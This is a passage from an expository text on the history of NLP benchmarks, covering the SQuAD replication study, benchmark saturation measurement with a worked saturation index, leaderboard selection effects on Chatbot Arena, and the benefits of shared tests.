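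They wrote the difference between a system's error on the old test, $L_S$, and on a new one, $L_{S'}$, as the sum of three gaps:

$$L_S-L_{S'}=(L_S-L_D)+(L_D-L_{D'})+(L_{D'}-L_{S'})$$

$L_D$ and $L_{D'}$ are the errors the system would have on an unlimited supply of questions of the old and new kinds. The first gap is overfitting, the second comes from any change in the kind of question, and the third comes from chance in which new questions are sampled.

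Miller and colleagues copied the original procedure closely to keep the second gap small. They drew 48 more articles from the same list of 10,000 Wikipedia pages, used versions from around June 2016, and gave crowdworkers the same instructions and the same pay, adjusted for inflation. They then repeated the procedure with newspaper articles, Reddit posts and Amazon product reviews. The table gives some of the F1 scores. BiDAF is an older question-answering system, and the human scores are from the researchers, who first did 500 practice questions. Their SQuAD score is from the development set, and the systems' scores are from the test set.

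| System | SQuAD 1.1 | New Wikipedia questions | Amazon reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| BiDAF | 77.2 | 76.5 | 56.2 |
| BiDAF with self-attention and ELMo | 85.9 | 83.8 | 69.2 |
| BERT-Large | 92.7 | 90.8 | 80.8 |
| XLNet | 95.1 | 92.3 | 81.7 |
| People | 95.1 | 92.4 | 92.1 |

Across all the systems, each extra point on the SQuAD test came with about 0.92 points on new Wikipedia questions. The newest systems' gains should have been much smaller on the new questions if years of submissions had fitted systems to the hidden test questions. XLNet led the ELMo system by 9.2 points on the original test and by 8.5 on the new one. Its lead was 12.5 points on questions about Amazon reviews, which nobody had been competing on.

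The comparison also revealed three systems whose development scores differed greatly from their test scores. Their developers had trained them on the development set.

SQuAD was a favourable case because its test questions stay private. The new questions also came from crowdworkers following the same instructions, so a shortcut based on how those workers write would still have worked. Miller and colleagues thus ruled out only one reason the gains might not have reflected real improvement. SWAG illustrates another, since BERT did well on it largely by recognising machine-written endings.

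### Computation, open code and demand

Increased computation, rather than the competition itself, may have raised the scores. XLNet took about 1,200 times as much computation to train as ELMo. A leaderboard gives a company one reason to spend more on training, but OpenAI had another. It kept enlarging its decoders through GPT-2 and GPT-3 because larger models did better on nearly everything it tried, even though it wasn't competing for first place on GLUE.

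Open code is another explanation for this progress. Microsoft raised BERT-Large's official GLUE score by 3.2 points within months, starting from weights that Google had released. Both explanations apply here, since the free weights made the work possible and GLUE gave the team a target.

Commercial and practical demand is easiest to see in models that leaderboards did not reward. In *Utility is in the Eye of the User*, Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2020) point to DistilBERT, which is 40% smaller than BERT and 60% faster while keeping 97% of its measured ability, and to ELECTRA for its efficient training. Neither size nor training efficiency affected a model's rank, but people built these models because users wanted them.

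Computation, shared code, commercial interest and the number of benchmarks all grew between 2018 and 2020, so it is hard to separate GLUE's effect from theirs. The most defensible claim is that shared tests directed some of the research effort and made its results comparable, but how much of that effort they created is unknown.

### When a high score leads to a new test

The third link has clear examples. SuperGLUE followed GLUE, HellaSwag followed SWAG, and MMLU-Pro followed MMLU after scores had stalled. But the new test often came before the old one was saturated. SuperGLUE appeared two months before XLNet passed GLUE's human baseline, and was a response to the trend in GLUE scores and to lessons from GLUE's mistakes.

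Ott and colleagues found that fewer new NLP benchmarks appeared in 2020 and that the focus shifted towards inference and reasoning. They thought the shift probably happened because models had become more capable in these areas. That is what the third link predicts, although a change in researchers' interests would look the same in their data.

In other cases, high scores did not lead to a replacement. HellaSwag is still widely used, and encoder developers still report GLUE scores to compare their models with older ones.

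### Measuring saturation

Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, studied which benchmarks saturate and why. They call a benchmark saturated if its scores no longer reliably separate the best models and those models are close to the highest performance observed. If only the first condition holds, they call it stagnated. They collected the top five scores on each of 60 text benchmarks, including GLUE and SuperGLUE. Most of the 60 appeared repeatedly in developers' reports between 2022 and 2025.

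Their saturation index compares the gap between the first and fifth scores with the expected noise. With the scores $s_1$ and $s_5$ as fractions and $n$ test questions, the noise and the index are

$$\mathrm{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{s_1(1-s_1)+s_5(1-s_5)}{n^{\alpha}}},\qquad S=\exp\left[-\left(\frac{s_1-s_5}{\mathrm{SE}}\right)^2\right]$$

An index near 1 means the top scores are bunched together, and one near 0 means they are well separated. The exponent $\alpha$ controls how much the size of the test counts. It would be 1 in ordinary statistics, but Akhtar and colleagues set it to 0.5 because their benchmarks range from a few dozen questions to several hundred thousand, and they did not want the largest to dominate.

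Suppose the best model scores 0.90 and the fifth-best 0.88 on a test of 10,000 questions. At the default setting, $n^{0.5}$ is 100, so the test counts as only 100 questions. The noise is √((0.09 + 0.1056) / 100), or 0.044. The gap of 0.02 is 0.45 times the noise, so the index is exp(−0.45²), or about 0.82. Akhtar and colleagues class this as high saturation (0.7 to 0.9).

If every question is counted, the noise is 0.0044, the gap is 4.5 times the noise, and the index is almost 0. By the usual standard, this test separates the two models very clearly, yet the default index classes it as highly saturated.

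At the default setting, 29 of the 60 benchmarks had an index of at least 0.7, and 14 of those had at least 0.9. These counts depend on $\alpha$. When Akhtar and colleagues changed it from 0.5 to 1, the benchmarks stayed in much the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.92, but only 18% stayed in the same category out of five. The index is therefore better for ranking benchmarks than for deciding how many are saturated.

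### Age, test size and secrecy

Akhtar and colleagues concluded that the age of a benchmark and the size of its test set were the most consistent predictors of saturation. The link with size arises partly because their saturation index itself depends on test size. If the top scores are 0.90 and 0.88, the index is 0.98 for a test of 100 questions, 0.82 for 10,000 and 0.13 for a million. Larger tests do separate models better, but this correlation is not independent evidence of that.

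The average index was 0.51 for benchmarks less than two years old and 0.60 for those more than five years old. The share with high saturation was 43% in the younger group and 55% in the older one. This trend was not statistically significant on its own, but age became a more consistent predictor in a model that also included test size, citations, format and several other properties. The data compare different benchmarks at one point in time and do not track any single test as it ages.

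Keeping the test answers private made no measurable difference to whether benchmarks became saturated. But only four of the 60 benchmarks were private, too few to show that privacy doesn't protect against saturation. Roughly half of all the benchmarks were saturated, so even if none of the four private ones had been, that result would occur by chance about 7% of the time.

Benchmarks with more citations were more saturated, but not significantly so after adjusting for age. This is weak evidence against the cycle, which predicts that the benchmarks attracting the most effort should saturate first. The evidence is weak because the sample consists of well-known benchmarks and because citations are a poor measure of effort, since many papers cite a dataset without trying to beat the record on it.

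A test can also have a high index when models are far from solving it. LiveBench, whose organisers regularly replace its questions, had an index of 0.99 with top scores of around 79%. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (Majumdar, 2026) applied the index to different kinds of task and found that the highly saturated mathematics tests all had near-perfect top scores, while most writing tests had levelled off well below the maximum.

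Majumdar's explanation for the plateau is that a writing prompt does not determine the best answer. The prompt could supply some of the missing information, such as the user's preferred style. The rest depends on the reader's taste and has no fixed value, so no model can predict it perfectly. Unreliable graders could also produce the plateau. In either case, harder writing prompts would not solve the problem, whereas a harder mathematics test is a sensible response to scores of 99%.

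### Attention depends on more than difficulty

The fourth link has the least evidence. SuperGLUE, BIG-Bench Hard and Humanity's Last Exam all used the models of the time to decide what to include. This guarantees room for improvement at the start and gives developers something to work on. SuperGLUE did attract Google, Microsoft and OpenAI within two years.

Difficulty was not among the seven properties that Ott and colleagues tested, so their study does not show whether hard tests become popular more often. MMLU became a standard test, though its questions were not filtered to remove those that models could answer. SuperGLUE was harder than GLUE, yet the developers of the main new encoders since 2024 mostly ignored it.

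Dehghani and colleagues compare the early spread of a benchmark to that of a social media post, where initial attention brings more attention. An influential paper can also revive an old test. For example, a test of whether models match verbs to their subjects became more popular after researchers used it to show an advantage of recurrent networks over Transformers, because it helped settle an argument.

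Popularity seems to reinforce itself more clearly than progress does. Koch and colleagues found that datasets from only twelve institutions accounted for more than half of all uses in their sample. They propose that researchers gain credibility by competing on a famous dataset, which makes the dataset and the institution behind it more famous. Dehghani and colleagues argue similarly that once a family of models wins, more people work on it and find better settings, which improves its scores further. A rival family might have done as well with the same effort.

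These loops can keep a field working on the same tests and methods for years. They can do so without each new benchmark arriving sooner than the last, and the lifespans of the tests after GLUE did not steadily shorten.

### What rankings reward and what they leave out

A rank changes only when one system overtakes another, while a user can benefit from any improvement. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky give the example of a task on which a simple word-counting system scores 78%, an LSTM 81% and a BERT-based system 92%. A small, fast model that scores 85% might suit many people, but it would not come first, so the leaderboard gives little reason to build it. Most leaderboards also ignore the cost of running a model. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky wanted them to require each model's size, speed and energy use, so that readers could rank the models by their own priorities.

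The choice of tasks can also decide the winner. Dehghani and colleagues averaged the SuperGLUE scores of about 55 models over every possible set of four of the eight tasks. The 70 sets produced six different winners and almost 60 different orders for the top few places. Many of the models were modifications of the same Transformer and probably had similar scores, so some reshuffling is unsurprising. Still, a narrow first place is weak evidence of which model would win on another reasonable selection of tasks.

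More recent leaderboards have problems that fixed tests do not. On Chatbot Arena, launched in 2023, people enter any prompt and vote for the better of two anonymous replies. Because users keep bringing new questions, the test should not become too easy, as GLUE did. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) studied two million of these comparisons in *The Leaderboard Illusion* and found that a few companies could test many versions of a model privately and publish only the scores they wanted. They counted 27 private versions from Meta before the release of Llama 4.

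Choosing the best of many scores inflates the result even if nobody trains on the test. If 27 equally good versions each received a rating with a standard error of 10 points, the highest rating would be about 20 points too high on average. In practice some versions are better than others, so part of the gain from choosing the highest-rated version is real.

Singh and colleagues also estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all the data from the site, while 83 models with public weights had together received about 30%. In their experiment, raising the share of Arena data in a model's training mix from 0 to 70% raised its win rate on ArenaHard, a test built from similar prompts, from 23.5% to 49.9%. They interpret this as fitting the leaderboard, but training on real users' questions could also make a model more useful to them, and a test from the same source cannot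 distinguish between these explanations. Several of the researchers disclose that they had entered models from Cohere, one of the competing companies.

### Cheap evidence that everyone can check

Fields without shared tests have had worse problems. Raji and colleagues object to general benchmarks but describe what specific ones achieved. In the 1980s, IBM and DARPA, the US defence research agency, promoted competitions in which all entrants received the same training data and a referee scored their systems. Researchers in speech recognition and translation, who had been getting results about twice a year, could then run an evaluation every hour. In face recognition, few groups reported results on common images before a shared database arrived in 1993, so researchers had no sound way to compare methods.

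Koch and colleagues add that a rich institution can pay for a dataset once and let everyone else use it. A small group then needs only a model to take part, although training one now costs more than creating the dataset. A common score also lets outsiders judge a claim without waiting for peer review or trusting a company's description of its own work.

Research on the language models of 2018 to 2021 benefited from common tests. Because BERT, XLNet and RoBERTa were evaluated on the same ones, Facebook's researchers could show that much of XLNet's apparent advantage came from longer training. The scores alone had been misleading, but the mistake would have been much harder to correct without common tests.

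### Harder tests and better tests

A new test can lower scores without measuring anything new. HellaSwag was much harder than SWAG at first, but later models could again answer many of its questions without the context.

SQuAD 2.0 was harder than SQuAD 1.1 for a better reason, since its unanswerable questions exposed a kind of guessing that the earlier version could not detect. SuperGLUE fixed GLUE's faulty pronoun task. The search tests that encoder developers used alongside GLUE revealed DeBERTaV3's main weakness.

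Akhtar and colleagues recommend that benchmark makers publish the uncertainty of each score and decide in advance when to revise or retire a test. They also recommend regular updates, but LiveBench's index shows that new questions do not necessarily separate the top models. To separate them, a test needs enough questions and must include ones on which the models really differ.

The new SQuAD questions from Miller and colleagues improved the measurement without a filter. XLNet matched people on Wikipedia paragraphs but scored about ten points below them on Amazon reviews. Differences in answer types, sentence complexity and the need for reasoning explained little of the drop. The researchers had not selected the reviews for XLNet's mistakes, so such selection cannot explain the gap.
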